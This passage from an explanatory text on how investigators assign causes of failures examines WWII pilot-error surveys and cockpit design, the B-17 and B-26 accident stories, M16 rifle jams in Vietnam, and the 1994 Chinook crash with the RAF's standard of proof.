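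Another 72 errors involved confusing the wheel and flap controls. In one case, a B-25 fully loaded with bombs and fuel was taking off from a 3,500-foot strip with trees at both ends. The pilot signaled for the wheels to come up, but the copilot instead raised the flaps, which were helping to keep the aircraft in the air. It sank and brushed along the treetops at 125 miles per hour. Pilots often told Fitts and Jones that they had confused the two controls because the controls were so close together.

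In 36 cases a pilot operated the correct kind of control for the wrong engine. The crew of a C-47 with about fifty people aboard had trouble with the right engine on takeoff and shut down the left one. When the right engine fails, the pilot has to push hard on the left rudder pedal, and Fitts and Jones suggested that the urge to relieve that pressure may make him reach for the left-hand button. They said they had no direct evidence for this.

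One account describes a P-47 fighter pilot on his first combat mission, in Burma. His engine began to falter about 15 miles from base, and he tried everything except changing fuel tanks, which he did only when his flight leader told him to. The engine still quit, and he crashed into a river and drowned. The men who recovered the aircraft found the fuel selector halfway between two tanks, where the engine could draw from neither. The official verdict was "100 percent pilot error". The man who reported the case thought this unfair, since the pilot was upset and believed he had turned the switch all the way.

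The pilot made errors, and one of them killed him. But a fuel selector that can stop between two tanks lets any frightened pilot cut off his engine's fuel when he thinks he has switched tanks. Fitts and Jones wanted the Air Force to make fuel flow automatic or, if that proved too difficult, to redesign the valve so that pilots could not leave it between tanks.

### Proposed remedies

Most of their other proposals followed the same approach, which Dekker later described as treating the error as a symptom. They wanted every aircraft to have its engine levers in the same order, with a distinctive knob on each control that a pilot has to find by touch. The flap handle was to be above the wheel handle and at least 12 inches from it, a rule the Air Force had already adopted for new aircraft. They suggested putting a light inside each engine's shutdown button to warn that the engine was failing.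 They also wanted lowering the wheels to take one movement instead of several, and anything a pilot needed during takeoff or landing to be within 28 inches of his shoulder.

Fitts and Jones did not expect any amount of training to stop people from forgetting, and they noted that a special effort to be careful could distract a pilot from his routine. They therefore proposed making it physically impossible to advance the throttles for takeoff while the flight controls were locked. Sixteen of their accounts described takeoffs with locked controls, including one by a B-24 crew who discovered the problem at 50 or 60 miles per hour, in the dark, on a short runway.

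The designers had reasons for the cockpits they built. Putting a lever near the machinery it worked was mechanically convenient, and rearranging an aircraft already in production would have taken time that nobody had during the war. Fitts and Jones conceded that making cockpits uniform would be very difficult, and they warned against fixing a standard so rigidly that nobody could improve it. Changing a standard would also do some harm at first, because pilots trained on the old arrangement would bring the wrong habits to the new one.

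### 270 errors with instruments

Fitts and Jones used much the same method for a companion report on mistakes in reading dials and signals, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They or their colleagues interviewed fifty pilots individually, using a wire recorder, and fifty more in groups of five to ten. They also distributed printed forms to serving and former pilots. Of the 524 forms returned, 187 described an instrument error. All the reports were anonymous, which removed one of the motives that had kept submarine captains quiet about their torpedo settings.

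The most common errors, 18 percent of the 270, involved instruments whose pointers turn more than once. In another 17 percent, pilots read an instrument backwards and corrected the wrong way, for example by steepening a bank they meant to level out or turning farther off their intended heading. Misunderstood signals and hard-to-read dials accounted for 14 percent each, confusion of one instrument with another for 13 percent, and reliance on broken instruments for 9 percent. Misread scales, bodily illusions and forgetting to look made up the rest.

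Misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet accounted for 36 of the 270 errors. The altimeter had to show heights up to about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or some 2,000 positions, on a dial less than three inches across. It used three pointers, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. Pilots tended to read the large pointer correctly and misread one of the others, and they usually thought they were higher than they were. One B-29 pilot practicing night landings flew his whole approach 1,000 feet too low and hit an open field short of the runway. The plane bounced, and he kept flying and landed safely.

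Some instruments had one pointer and a small window that showed how many full turns the pointer had made. The number in the window moved continuously, so by the time the pointer was most of the way around, the next number was easier to see than the correct one. A pilot could then read an engine speed of 1,850 revolutions per minute as 2,850. After his generator failed, a student in a P-38 fighter set his propellers for what he thought was 2,600. When he had to abandon a landing and climb away, he couldn't get enough power and came down in the water. Investigators later found that he had set them for about 1,600.

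First pilots made 125 of the errors and cadets 48, so beginners were not the only ones who made them. But nobody counted how many hours each group had flown, and first pilots may have done more of the flying. The comparison between day and night is slightly better. Of the 220 errors with a known time of day, 80 happened at night. Since most flying took place in daylight, Fitts and Jones concluded that pilots were somewhat more likely to misread instruments in the dark.

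The errors came from 34 types of aircraft, in numbers that seemed to Fitts and Jones roughly proportional to the time pilots spent flying each type. A design defect could still be to blame even though no cockpit stood out, because aircraft of many types carried the same kind of altimeter, and a fault in it would produce errors in all of them. Comparing one aircraft with another can't detect such a fault, so an experimenter has to give pilots a different dial to read. Walter Grether, a colleague at the laboratory, was already doing that.

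### What the surveys could not measure

Both surveys relied on pilots who chose to describe a mistake. Fitts and Jones received proportionally fewer usable answers about instruments than about controls, and they could not tell whether pilots made fewer mistakes with instruments, failed to notice them or had more trouble remembering them. A dramatic mix-up of wheels and flaps is easier to remember than a small misreading that did no harm.

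Nobody counted the flights on which nothing went wrong either, so nobody can convert the 16 percent into a risk per flight. It is the share of pilots' accounts that involved confusing wheels and flaps. The 72 confusions might have happened in 72,000 landings, a rate of one in 1,000, or in 7.2 million, a rate of one in 100,000, and the share would be the same.

Pilots who died could not answer the surveys, either. Witnesses reported a few fatal cases, such as the P-47 in Burma, but a pilot who misread his altimeter and flew alone into a hillside at night would probably never be counted. The surveys may therefore understate the most dangerous errors.

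A further difficulty is that Fitts and Jones did not set out to test whether cockpit design caused accidents. They assumed that it caused a great many and looked for the details. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) overstates the results when it says they confirm that many supposed pilot errors were really problems of cockpit design. The accounts of confused engine levers come close to the comparison in the invented example, because the pilots' old habits matched the layouts of their old aircraft. Many of the other accounts show only that a better design might have prevented the mistake.

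In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) described such surveys more modestly, as ways to find and define problems that experimenters would then have to study under controlled conditions.

Fitts also described a way of dividing the errors of a whole system between people and machines, based on work by Alphonse Chapanis, another psychologist who had worked at Wright Field. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, their typical sizes combine as

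total error = √(human error² + machine error²)

With a human error of 50 and a machine error of 10, the total is about 51. Eliminating the machine error would reduce the total only to 50, an improvement of 2 percent. But a clearer dial that cut the human error from 50 to 25 would reduce the total to about 27, about half of what it was, with the same operator and training. Even when most of the error enters through the operator, changing the equipment may be the best way to reduce it.

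### Chapanis and the B-17

Chapanis is better known for a story about the B-17 bomber. According to Walsh, B-17s, B-25s and P-47s were crashing on landing unusually often during the war, the B-17 most of all, though the aircraft were working properly and the pilots were well trained. Chapanis noticed that the controls for the wheels and flaps were side by side and almost indistinguishable. In the C-47 they were well apart and worked differently, and its pilots were not raising their wheels after landing.

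According to UX Magazine's *Pilot Error Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come*, manufacturing constraints prevented Chapanis from moving the controls apart on existing aircraft. He put a small rubber-tired wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Designers still use this technique, called *shape coding*.

There is good contemporary evidence that pilots confused the landing-gear and flap controls, including the 72 accounts that Fitts and Jones collected. The evidence for singling out the B-17 is weaker. The Association for Psychological Science mentions only B-17s and says their switches were identical. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a thread on a forum for aviation enthusiasts, technique72 asked whether anyone could confirm the story. Another member consulted Boeing's drawings and concluded that every B-17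 from the E model onward left the factory with a spring-loaded guard that the pilot had to lift before using the landing-gear switch. The flap switch had no such guard.

The first B-17E flew in September 1941, before Chapanis reached the laboratory. If the forum member read the drawings correctly, most wartime B-17 pilots had switches that already felt different from each other. This makes the claim of identical switches doubtful for most of the B-17s that fought. It doesn't refute the story, because the reading is an amateur's and a tired pilot can lift a guard out of habit.

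The modern version of the B-17 story probably owes much to a history of human factors that the psychologist Stanley Roscoe wrote for the HFES, the field's American professional society, in 1997, more than fifty years after the events. An earlier account may survive in the laboratory's wartime files, but until someone produces it, the story's origin remains uncertain.

There is even less evidence that the new knobs solved the problem. Walsh writes that they "virtually eliminated" the confusion but gives no accident figures from before or after the change. In 1947 Fitts and Jones were still recommending that the Air Force adopt shape-coded knobs. They said that most aircraft no longer had the wheel and flap controls close together, and they expected the 12-inch rule to reduce the mistake in new ones. If accidents did become rarer, greater spacing may have helped as much as the knobs. Different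 shapes also do not prevent every mistake. A member of the same forum, who works at a flying school, described a pilot who reached for the flaps in a twin-engine trainer and retracted the wheels, even though the switches were different.

### The B-26 Marauder

Lack of training was a more plausible cause of accidents in the B-26 Marauder, a fast twin-engine bomber. The Army ordered it from the Glenn L. Martin Company in 1939 on the basis of drawings, without waiting for a prototype. Martin met the Army's demand for speed partly by giving the aircraft a small wing for its weight. The B-26 therefore had to land unusually fast, and it left pilots little room for error when an engine failed on takeoff. Many of the pilots training on it in Florida had just finished flying school, and so many crashed that "one a day in Tampa Bay" became a joke at their base.

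The official inquiries disagreed about what was wrong. The Truman Committee, which also investigated the Liberty ships, criticized the short wing. General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, asked Jimmy Doolittle, a famous test pilot, to investigate. By the usual account, Doolittle concluded that the aircraft was basically sound and blamed inexperienced pilots and mechanics, and loads too heavy for it to fly on one engine. His assistant toured the training bases and showed crews that they could take off, turn and land with one engine stopped.

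The Army improved the training, and Martin lengthened the wing by six feet and enlarged the tail. The accident rate fell sharply, and the B-26 later had one of the lowest combat loss rates of any American bomber.

Because the changes overlapped, we can't tell from the fall in accidents how much each contributed. Instructors and mechanics were also gaining experience in the same months. Training may have helped more than the longer wing, because Martin added equipment at the same time, which made the later aircraft heavier, so their landing speed did not fall much. But the crews' improvement doesn't prove that the original design was acceptable. An aircraft that only well-prepared pilots can fly safely is a poor choice for an air force that has to train thousands of beginners quickly.

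To separate the effects, an investigator would need the four figures from the invented example: accidents per thousand flights under the old and new training, in short-winged and long-winged aircraft. If retrained crews had as few accidents in the short-winged bombers as in the long-winged ones, the training would explain the improvement. Even then, the investigator would have to check that commanders had not given the older aircraft to their best pilots.

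### Cars and computers

Forty years later, in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989) adapted Fitts and Jones's questions to compare errors in flying, driving and using computers, and sorted the answers into the original classes. The classes for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors, and drivers and computer users made very similar control errors. The researchers concluded that the details of human error may change with the technology while the general kinds stay much the same.

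That is plausible, since a driver can press the wrong pedal for much the same reason that a pilot pulls the wrong lever. But a mistake counts as a substitution error whether the controls are confusing or the operator is careless. An investigator can use the classes to decide which mistakes to count, but to find out whether the layout caused them, the investigator still has to give similar people a different layout and count again.

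## Checking what changed before the failures: the M16 rifle in Vietnam

Investigators can sometimes compare faulty equipment with an older version instead of building a second version themselves. The M16 rifle had impressed many of its early testers, so investigators could ask what had changed before it began to jam in Vietnam. Between 1963 and 1966, the U.S. Army changed the rifle's gunpowder, issued the rifle to many more soldiers, and used it in combat in the tropics, all without properly testing these changes.

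### From the AR-15 to the M16

Eugene Stoner of Armalite, a California company, began designing the rifle in 1957, after an Army general asked for a light weapon that fired small, fast bullets. Armalite called it the AR-15. In its first Army test, in 1958, it jammed less often than the M14, the heavier rifle the Army had just adopted. The test used only four rifles of each type, and both failed too often, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). The panel of officers collected more than 3,500 documents for the report.

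In tests through 1962, the AR-15 had 14.3 malfunctions per 1,000 rounds, against 11.6 for the M14. Its rate fell to 3.0 in a further evaluation that winter. The Defense Department's research agency tried out 1,000 AR-15s in Vietnam in 1962 and reported that the rifle was outstanding. An article on the history website Bunk calls the early rifle "a brilliant technical success" that bureaucrats spoiled, though the early test figures are less favorable.

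In 1963 the Secretary of Defense made the Army the rifle's buyer for all the services and told it to allow only necessary changes. The Army planned a single purchase of about 85,000 rifles for its airborne and special forces while it waited for a more advanced weapon that never arrived.

Cartridges for the AR-15 then contained IMR 4475, a Du Pont powder made of short hollow tubes. The specification called for a bullet speed of 3,250 feet per second, give or take 40, and a chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch. Du Pont said it could not meet both requirements, and the Army struggled to find a company that would bid on the first million of the 150 million rounds it needed that year, so the Army tested other powders between 17 March and 10 April 1964. It approved two, including WC 846, a *ball powder* from Olin Mathieson with roughly spherical grains.

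The testers did not measure how fast the rifle fired with each powder. On 24 or 25 March, with more than two weeks of testing left, a representative of Colt's, the rifle's manufacturer, told the committee overseeing the program that ball powder made the rifle fire faster than the specification allowed. Nobody added a firing-rate measurement to the tests. In June the Army permitted Colt's to deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds a minute, 50 above the old limit.

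As the war expanded, the Army agreed in December 1965 to give M16s to its infantry battalions in Vietnam, at the request of the American commander there. By September 1966 troops in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds, 89 million of them loaded with ball powder. That autumn, units began to report many jams. The worst kind was a *failure to extract*, in which the spent cartridge case stuck in the chamber and the soldier often had to knock it out with a cleaning rod. A history of the rifle reviewed by HistoryNet documents that some men died because of such malfunctions.

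Cleaning equipment and training had not kept up with the rifles. By June 1963 Stoner and an Air Force marksmanship unit had both said the rifle needed a special chamber brush. The Army did not sign a contract for one until May 1966, and some riflemen in Vietnam still had no brush in February 1968. From early 1966, infantrymen bound for Vietnam were supposed to receive eight hours of instruction, which did not require them to fire on automatic or adjust their sights. The 196th Infantry Brigade received its M16s ten days before it left the United States.

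The Army and other agencies had tested the rifle about 250 times, but only two of those tests took place in the tropics.

### How powder affects the rifle

Burning powder produces gas, which drives the bullet down the barrel and swells the brass case against the chamber walls. When the bullet passes a small hole partway along the barrel, some of the gas escapes through the hole, flows back along a tube and pushes the *bolt carrier* to the rear. The carrier unlocks the bolt, and a hook on the bolt, the *extractor*, pulls out the spent case. The carrier then runs back against the *buffer*, a shock absorber in the stock, and a spring drives the carrier forward again to load the next round.

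The pressure at the hole therefore matters as well as the pressure in the chamber. In a February 1966 report, the Army's Frankford Arsenal compared a batch of cartridges loaded with ball powder with a batch loaded with Du Pont's. The ball powder produced lower pressure in the chamber but higher pressure at the hole. This happens when a powder burns more gradually, because its gas is still at higher pressure when the bullet reaches the hole. Ball powder could do well on the two measurements that had given Du Pont trouble and still push the carrier back too hard.

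A harder push shortens the firing cycle. At a firing rate of r rounds per minute, each cycle lasts

t = 60 / r

seconds. Time's *Defense Powder Pains*, an article from 1967, reported that ball powder had raised the rate from about 850 to 1,000 rounds a minute, which would shorten the cycle from 0.071 to 0.060 seconds. If every part of the cycle sped up equally, the moving parts would carry

(1,000 / 850)² ≈ 1.38

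times as much energy. Army tests found somewhat lower rates, up to about 960, or 1.28 times the energy.

The extra energy caused several kinds of failure. The carrier could slam shut and bounce, so the hammer hit the firing pin too weakly to fire the next round. The bolt could also start to open while the case was still swollen tightly against the chamber, which made the extractor more likely to slip off the rim or tear it.

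Ball powder also left more dirt. USATECOM's *Product Improvement Test Final Report Submachine Gun 5.56 MM XM177E2* (1968), a report by the Army's testing command on a short version of the M16, found worse fouling with ball powder than with a newer Du Pont powder. In a later test in Panama, carbon collected around the firing pin and stopped some rifles from firing.

The chamber contributed to stuck cases regardless of which powder was used. Its bare steel rusted and pitted in a wet climate, and a case that swelled into the pits was hard to pull out. *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968) describes a test in which rifles were put in salt water and then stored in hot, humid conditions. The bare chambers pitted, while chrome plating helped others resist the damage. In a dust test, cases from bare chambers had bent rims, a sign that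 the extractor had pulled harder to get them out.

A rifle that fires too slowly can also jam, because the carrier may not have enough energy to travel far enough back to pick up the next round, or to push the round fully into the chamber. Bruno and colleagues concluded that the best firing rate was near the middle of the range they measured. They also found that cleaning and oiling a rifle raised its firing rate by an average of 74 rounds a minute. Frequent cleaning generally helped rifles with bare chambers, but it could make the failures associated with fast firing more common.

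### Malfunction rates

The Army tested several combinations of powder and buffer. In the table, "Du Pont" refers to several Du Pont powders of the same general type as the original powder.

| Test | Buffer | Powder | Malfunctions per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army comparison of small arms, 1965–66: M16 | Old | Both | 11.15 |
| Same comparison: Colt's automatic rifle, nearly identical to the M16 | New | Both | 3.02 |
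| Field test in Panama, January 1968 | New | Ball | 1.96 |
| Field test in Panama, January 1968 | New | Du Pont | 4.81 |
| Colt's factory firing tests, 1967–68 | Mostly new | Ball | 0.52 |
| Troop training at three American bases | Not stated | Both | 0.44 |
| Reports from troops in Southeast Asia | Mixed | Mixed | 0.08 |

The first two rows come from the U.S. Army panel and the rest from Bruno and colleagues. The panel had doubts about the 1965–66 comparison. Some of its tests in harsh conditions used only two M16s, one of which had its own fault that kept it from ejecting spent cases. The totals also combined very different tests, such as 3,000 rounds in extreme cold and 20 rounds in mud. The difference between the buffers is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is unreliable.

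The last row is the least believable. It implies one malfunction in 12,400 rounds in a war zone, compared with one in 296 in the Panama test. The Defense Department's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had designed that test to resemble Vietnam. Bruno and colleagues thought troops had probably not reported every malfunction. An official who relied on such reports would have thought the rifle about forty times as reliable as it was in Panama, much as the Bureau of Ordnance overrated its torpedoes by relying on the captains' count of nine duds.

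The Panama test compared four environments. The next table gives the estimated chance that a rifle would fire its first 500 rounds in each one without a malfunction. All the M16s had the new buffer, and some had chrome chambers.

| Environment | M16, ball powder | M16, Du Pont powder | M14, ball powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, with salt spray and sand | 45% | 19% | 59% |
| Swamp | 51% | 13% | 59% |
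| Rain forest | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Dusty upland | 53% | 20% | 52% |

Climate affected how often the M16 jammed, but powder had a larger effect, and which powder performed worse depended on the rifle's buffer. With the new buffer, M16s firing Du Pont powder jammed about two and a half times as often as those firing ball powder. With the old buffer, Frankford Arsenal had found more jams with ball powder after firing 12,000 rounds from each of six rifles. Another Army test tried both buffers with both powders, and on automatic fire the worse powder again depended on the buffer, although the result was not statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that the old buffer suited Du Pont powder, which made the rifle fire more slowly, and the new buffer suited ball powder, which made it fire faster.

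Soldiers in Vietnam used ball powder with the old buffer for well over a year, so the Panama result does not show that the 1964 change was harmless. The Panama test also did not measure how the original Du Pont powder would have performed, because it used a newer type, IMR 8208M.

Evidence on how the powder affected stuck cases is weaker. In the panel's record of tests over the years, failures to extract fell sharply after the Army approved ball powder, presumably because the bolt pulled harder. Bruno and colleagues list failures to extract among the failures associated with fast firing. Both could be right, since a bolt needs enough energy to pull out a case but may pull too early if it has too much. But the panel warned that its record combined tests done under very different conditions, and the Panama figures come from rifles that already had the new buffer. Neither is a good measure of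 how the powder affected extraction in Vietnam in 1966.

### The Army's explanation

The Army first blamed the failures on dirt. A team from its Weapons Command toured Vietnam from 21 October to 2 December 1966, mainly to teach maintenance, and confirmed that the rifles were malfunctioning. It concluded that the main causes were poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts. It found rifles dripping with oil, carbon in the chambers, grit in the magazines, and 21 rounds forced into magazines made for 20. It also noted shortages of manuals, cleaning equipment and spare parts, and found that many officers and sergeants knew little about the rifle.

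Some later evidence supported the team. In late summer 1967, Defense Department inspectors questioned 1,585 men in Vietnam. They attributed most stoppages to failures to extract, which they blamed on dirty or corroded cartridges and badly maintained chambers. At Fort Polk, Louisiana, trainees fired 350,023 rounds with 118 malfunctions, and the Army attributed 92 of these (78 percent) to inadequate cleaning.

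One division's experience also suggests that preparation helped. The 1st Cavalry Division had received its M16s in the summer of 1965, before most other infantry. In late 1966 it told the visiting team that it was having no trouble with the rifle and wanted instruction only for its repair shop. Most of its ammunition almost certainly contained ball powder, since about nine-tenths of the ammunition in Vietnam did. But the division's statement was not a count of jams, and pride may have kept it from complaining.

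The inspections also found problems that cleaning could not fix. In April and May 1967, another team from the Weapons Command found that maintenance and the supply of cleaning materials had improved a good deal, and that the main remaining problem was pitted chambers and copper deposits in the barrels. The team estimated that about a tenth of the M16s in Vietnam would need new barrels every three months. The Marines, who received the rifle in the spring of 1967, later found about 65 percent of theirs unserviceable because of pitted chambers. Regular cleaning can slow pitting, but it can't repair a rifle that was already pitted when the soldier received it.

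The panel surveyed more than 2,000 men in early 1968 and found that they cleaned their rifles almost daily but their magazines and ammunition only about once a week. About 23 percent oiled their cartridges, against all published instructions. Yet 24 percent had received no M16 training before reaching Vietnam, and 28 percent received none after arriving. Cartridge cases were still sticking in the chamber often enough to shake the men's confidence. The panel concluded that improving the rifle deserved as much emphasis as improving its care.

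### The Ichord subcommittee and the Army's reply

Soldiers wrote home about their rifles, and their parents sent the letters to Congress. In May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee set up a subcommittee under Richard Ichord, a Missouri Democrat. When it visited Vietnam in June, at least half the men it interviewed had experienced serious malfunctions, mostly failures to extract, and about half would have preferred the M14. An Army colonel who went along could not link the malfunctions to any particular lubricant or make of ammunition.

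The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program*, published on 19 October 1967, put most of the blame on the Army. It called ball powder the major contributor to the malfunctions and said that test data did not support the Army's decision to adopt the powder. It also accepted part of the Army's explanation, finding that shortages of cleaning equipment and poor training had contributed, and that commanders in both the Army and the Marines had neglected to supervise the care of the rifles.

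The subcommittee's most damaging finding was that the Army let Colt's run its acceptance tests with Du Pont powder only, while most of the ammunition in Vietnam contained ball powder. Colt's had told the Army that more than half its rifles would exceed the limit on firing rate if it tested them with both powders. The subcommittee said that the failure of Army officials to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

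The U.S. Army panel replied to all 31 of the subcommittee's findings and recommendations the following June, agreeing with 16, disagreeing with ten and taking no clear position on five. It accepted the finding about Colt's tests and agreed that officials had known since March 1964 that ball powder raised the firing rate. It also agreed that the Army had been slow to tighten inspections. According to the subcommittee, the government inspector at Colt's acted only after reading about the jams in a newspaper, then found too many chambers that did not meet the specification. Some cartridge cases may therefore have stuck because the chambers were badly made, which would be a manufacturing fault rather than a design defect.

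The panel rejected the claim that ball powder was the major cause. It said the claim was true of the total number of malfunctions but not of the most serious kind, failures to extract, which it attributed to poor cleaning, worn extractors and pitted chambers. The distinction is fair, since failures to extract made up only about 5 percent of malfunctions in Panama, but soldiers could not immediately clear a third of them.

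The panel's reply about the 1964 decision is much weaker. The panel formally rejected the subcommittee's claim that test data did not support the change of powder. But in the same entry it conceded the point, admitting that it could find no record of adequate testing and that the Army had not based the change on test data.

The panel said it had found no evidence that anyone had willfully failed to act. The project manager believed that poor quality control at the factory was making the rifles fire too fast. He was also trying to solve a supply problem for a rifle that the Army expected to buy only once. The panel also argued that issuing the M16 quickly had greatly increased the firepower of American units and helped them beat off enemy attacks. These are reasonable defenses of the haste, but they don't explain why nobody measured the firing rate after Colt's raised the problem. The panel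 itself called that omission the most notable example of incomplete testing.

### How "dirty rifle" and "wrong powder" can both be true

The two explanations can both be correct. The following table shows invented figures for jams per 1,000 rounds.

| | Old powder | New powder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rifles | 1 | 2 |
| Dirty rifles | 2 | 8 |

Suppose every soldier has a dirty rifle and the new powder, so the jam rate is 8. A training officer points out that cleaning the rifles would lower the rate to 2, preventing 75 percent of the jams. An ammunition engineer points out that returning to the old powder would do the same. Both are right. The two shares add up to 150 percent because most of the jams need both causes, so removing either one prevents them. Dirt alone adds one jam and the new powder alone adds one, but together they add seven.

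An investigator's findings depend on which combinations of powder and rifle cleanliness he can observe. The surveys in Vietnam mainly covered rifles firing ball powder, since nearly everyone there had it. Investigators could compare careful soldiers with careless ones, but they could not see the effect of the powder because the type of powder hardly varied. An engineer who tested both powders only in clean rifles might think the change trivial. For much of the period, Colt's acceptance tests used new rifles and Du Pont powder, the conditions in which the rifle performed best.

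The 78 percent figure from Fort Polk has the same limitation. It may be a good estimate of the share of jams that better cleaning would have prevented in those rifles, which apparently had bare chambers. But it doesn't follow that the rifle and ammunition caused only the other 22 percent.

Responsibility for each cause depends on who could have changed it, which the table doesn't show. A private could clean his rifle more carefully and stop oiling his cartridges, and it is fair to hold a trained soldier responsible for that, as armies generally do. But he could not choose his powder or plate his chamber, and to clean the chamber properly he needed a brush that the Army took three years to order. He might not have had instructions either, because the Weapons Command's interpretation of a regulation led it to ship rifles without their manuals. The manuals also contradicted one another.

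The Army had thus made the rifle need more cleaning while giving many soldiers fewer means to clean it. Poor cleaning was often an operator error and contributed to jams, but it was wrong to call it the main cause.

### What changed and what did not

The Army approved ball powder in the spring of 1964, but widespread complaints began only in the autumn of 1966, just after ordinary infantry battalions received the rifle. Many of these battalions were poorly trained on it, so an investigator who looked only at the latest change would have blamed the soldiers and missed the powder.

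The long gap is not good evidence that the powder was harmless, though. Relatively few Americans had carried the rifle in combat before 1966, and residue, worn parts and rust take time to cause failures. Tests that varied only the powder are better evidence than dates, and the Army had results from such tests by early 1966, before most of the complaints.

Investigators looking only for changes to the rifle would also have missed the chamber, which had been bare steel since the first AR-15. The 1,000 rifles tried in Vietnam in 1962 had bare chambers and Du Pont powder, and the testers were delighted with them. But those rifles were new, and the trial was small compared with years of use by whole divisions. The bare chamber was a latent condition that did little harm until large numbers of rifles spent months in the wet. The list of changes therefore has to include where and how long people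 use the equipment, as well as alterations to it.

### Which repairs worked

| Date | Change | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| From October 1966 | Maintenance teams, new instructions and more cleaning equipment | Inspectors saw better maintenance by spring 1967, but the new buffer was arriving at the same time |
| Late 1966 and early 1967 | Two ammunition plants began to use IMR 8208M, a new Du Pont powder | None; it did worse than ball powder in Panama |
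| From December 1966 | New buffer in new rifles, then in old ones | Far fewer malfunctions in the 1965–66 comparison, but no clear effect on stuck cases |
| From September 1967 | Chrome-plated chambers | Failures to extract at Colt's factory fell to zero in early 1968 |
| February 1968 | Plan to teach the M16 in basic training | Too late to explain earlier improvement |

The buffer did the most to reduce the total number of malfunctions, since nearly identical rifles with and without it performed very differently in the same series of tests. Chrome plating probably did the most to reduce stuck cases. Chrome-plated submachine guns had fewer of them in the USATECOM test, and the salt-water test shows why plating would help. Plating also had a drawback, since chrome-plated rifles in Panama failed more often to eject the spent case.

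Better cleaning must have helped too. Defense Department inspectors credited training and discipline for the rifle's steady improvement after June 1967. But the Army was fitting new buffers in the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed, as with the B-26's longer wing and better training.

The Army never went back to the old powder, so that cannot be what fixed the rifle. After the Panama test, the Defense Department suspended the use of IMR 8208M in ordinary cartridges, so all of them used ball powder, and kept Du Pont powder for tracers. Ball powder had been wrong for the rifle as it was in 1964, and the Army solved the problem by changing the rifle.

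Blaming soldiers did not delay the buffer, because Colt's had proposed it in January 1966 and the Army had approved it by July, before the wave of complaints. The earlier delay, which began with Colt's warning in March 1964, came from missing tests and from the project manager's belief that the factory was at fault. Blame may have delayed the chrome chamber by about four months, from December 1966, when the first team's visit ended, to April 1967, when Colt's proposed the plating. The Army sent 12 chrome-plated rifles to Vietnam for a trial, but when a team looked for them in May, it found only two, and nobody had recorded how any of the 12 had performed.

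## Who investigates, and on what standard of proof

The House subcommittee and the Army's panel studied much the same record of the M16 but disagreed about whether ball powder was the main cause of the rifle's jams. An inquiry's verdict can depend on who conducts it and on the *standard of proof*, which is how sure investigators must be to make a finding. A British civil court must find a claim more likely than not (the balance of probabilities), and a criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. In 1994 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a stricter standard than either for finding dead aircrew negligent.

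### The Chinook on the Mull of Kintyre

On the evening of 2 June 1994, the RAF Chinook helicopter ZD576 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in western Scotland. The crash killed the four crew and all 25 passengers, who were members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community travelling to a conference near Inverness. The helicopter had no voice or data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage.

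Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011), in *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, describe the final moments, which investigators pieced together largely from the navigation computer. When the helicopter was 0.95 nautical miles from the point of impact, someone in the cockpit set the computer for the next landmark, which lay slightly to the left. The helicopter did not turn. At its ground speed of 174 knots, it had

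0.95 / 174 × 3,600 ≈ 20 seconds

left to fly. A few seconds later it was at about 470 feet, and it was climbing at about 1,000 feet a minute. At that rate it would have needed nearly another minute to rise above the 1,404-foot summit. About four seconds before impact, the pilots pulled the nose up hard.

A Board of Inquiry of three RAF officers, led by Wing Commander Andrew Pulford, spent eight months on the case. They thought the most probable cause was that the crew had chosen too slow a climb. But they could not tell how or why the crew had got into that position, so they made no finding of negligence. Senior commanders then reviewed the report under RAF procedure, and two of them, Air Vice-Marshal John Day and Air Chief Marshal William Wratten, found both pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, "negligent to a gross degree". The RAF's manual allowed such a finding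 against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

Day and Wratten had a serious case against the pilots. Witnesses on the headland were in fog, and a crew that lost sight of the ground was supposed to turn away or climb as fast as possible to 2,400 feet. This crew did neither and flew toward high ground at an airspeed of 150 knots. Wratten argued that the pilots were in control because they had changed the landmark and pulled up the nose. Day called the decision the hardest of his RAF career. He was apparently the first officer in his position to ask the RAF's lawyers for advice, and his staff agreed with him unanimously.

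Philip and colleagues accepted that the two men believed they were doing their duty, but concluded they had treated inferences as facts. Nobody knew what the pilots could see or whether they had agreed on what to do. The civilian engineer who examined the wreckage, A. N. Cable, had found no malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly in a radar altimeter. He thought he would probably have found one if it had happened, but could not be certain.

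Day replied that every wreckage report contains such caveats, so by that reasoning nobody could ever find dead aircrew negligent. This is a good argument against the rule, but he still had to apply it because it was in force.

Lord Lloyd, a retired judge, told the House of Lords that a lack of evidence for engine failure was no evidence either way. That goes slightly too far, because a thorough search that finds nothing makes a malfunction less likely. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance of a malfunction before anyone examined the wreckage, and that a malfunction had a 30 percent chance of leaving no trace. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a malfunction is

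(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 percent

On these invented figures, a civil court could reasonably dismiss the possibility of a malfunction, but an officer who must have no doubt whatsoever could not.

| Inquiry | Standard of proof | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| RAF Board, February 1995 | No doubt whatsoever, for negligence | Too slow a climb was the most probable cause; no finding of negligence |
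| Day and Wratten, spring 1995 | No doubt whatsoever | Both pilots were grossly negligent |
| Scottish fatal accident inquiry, 1996 | Balance of probabilities | The judge could not determine the cause |
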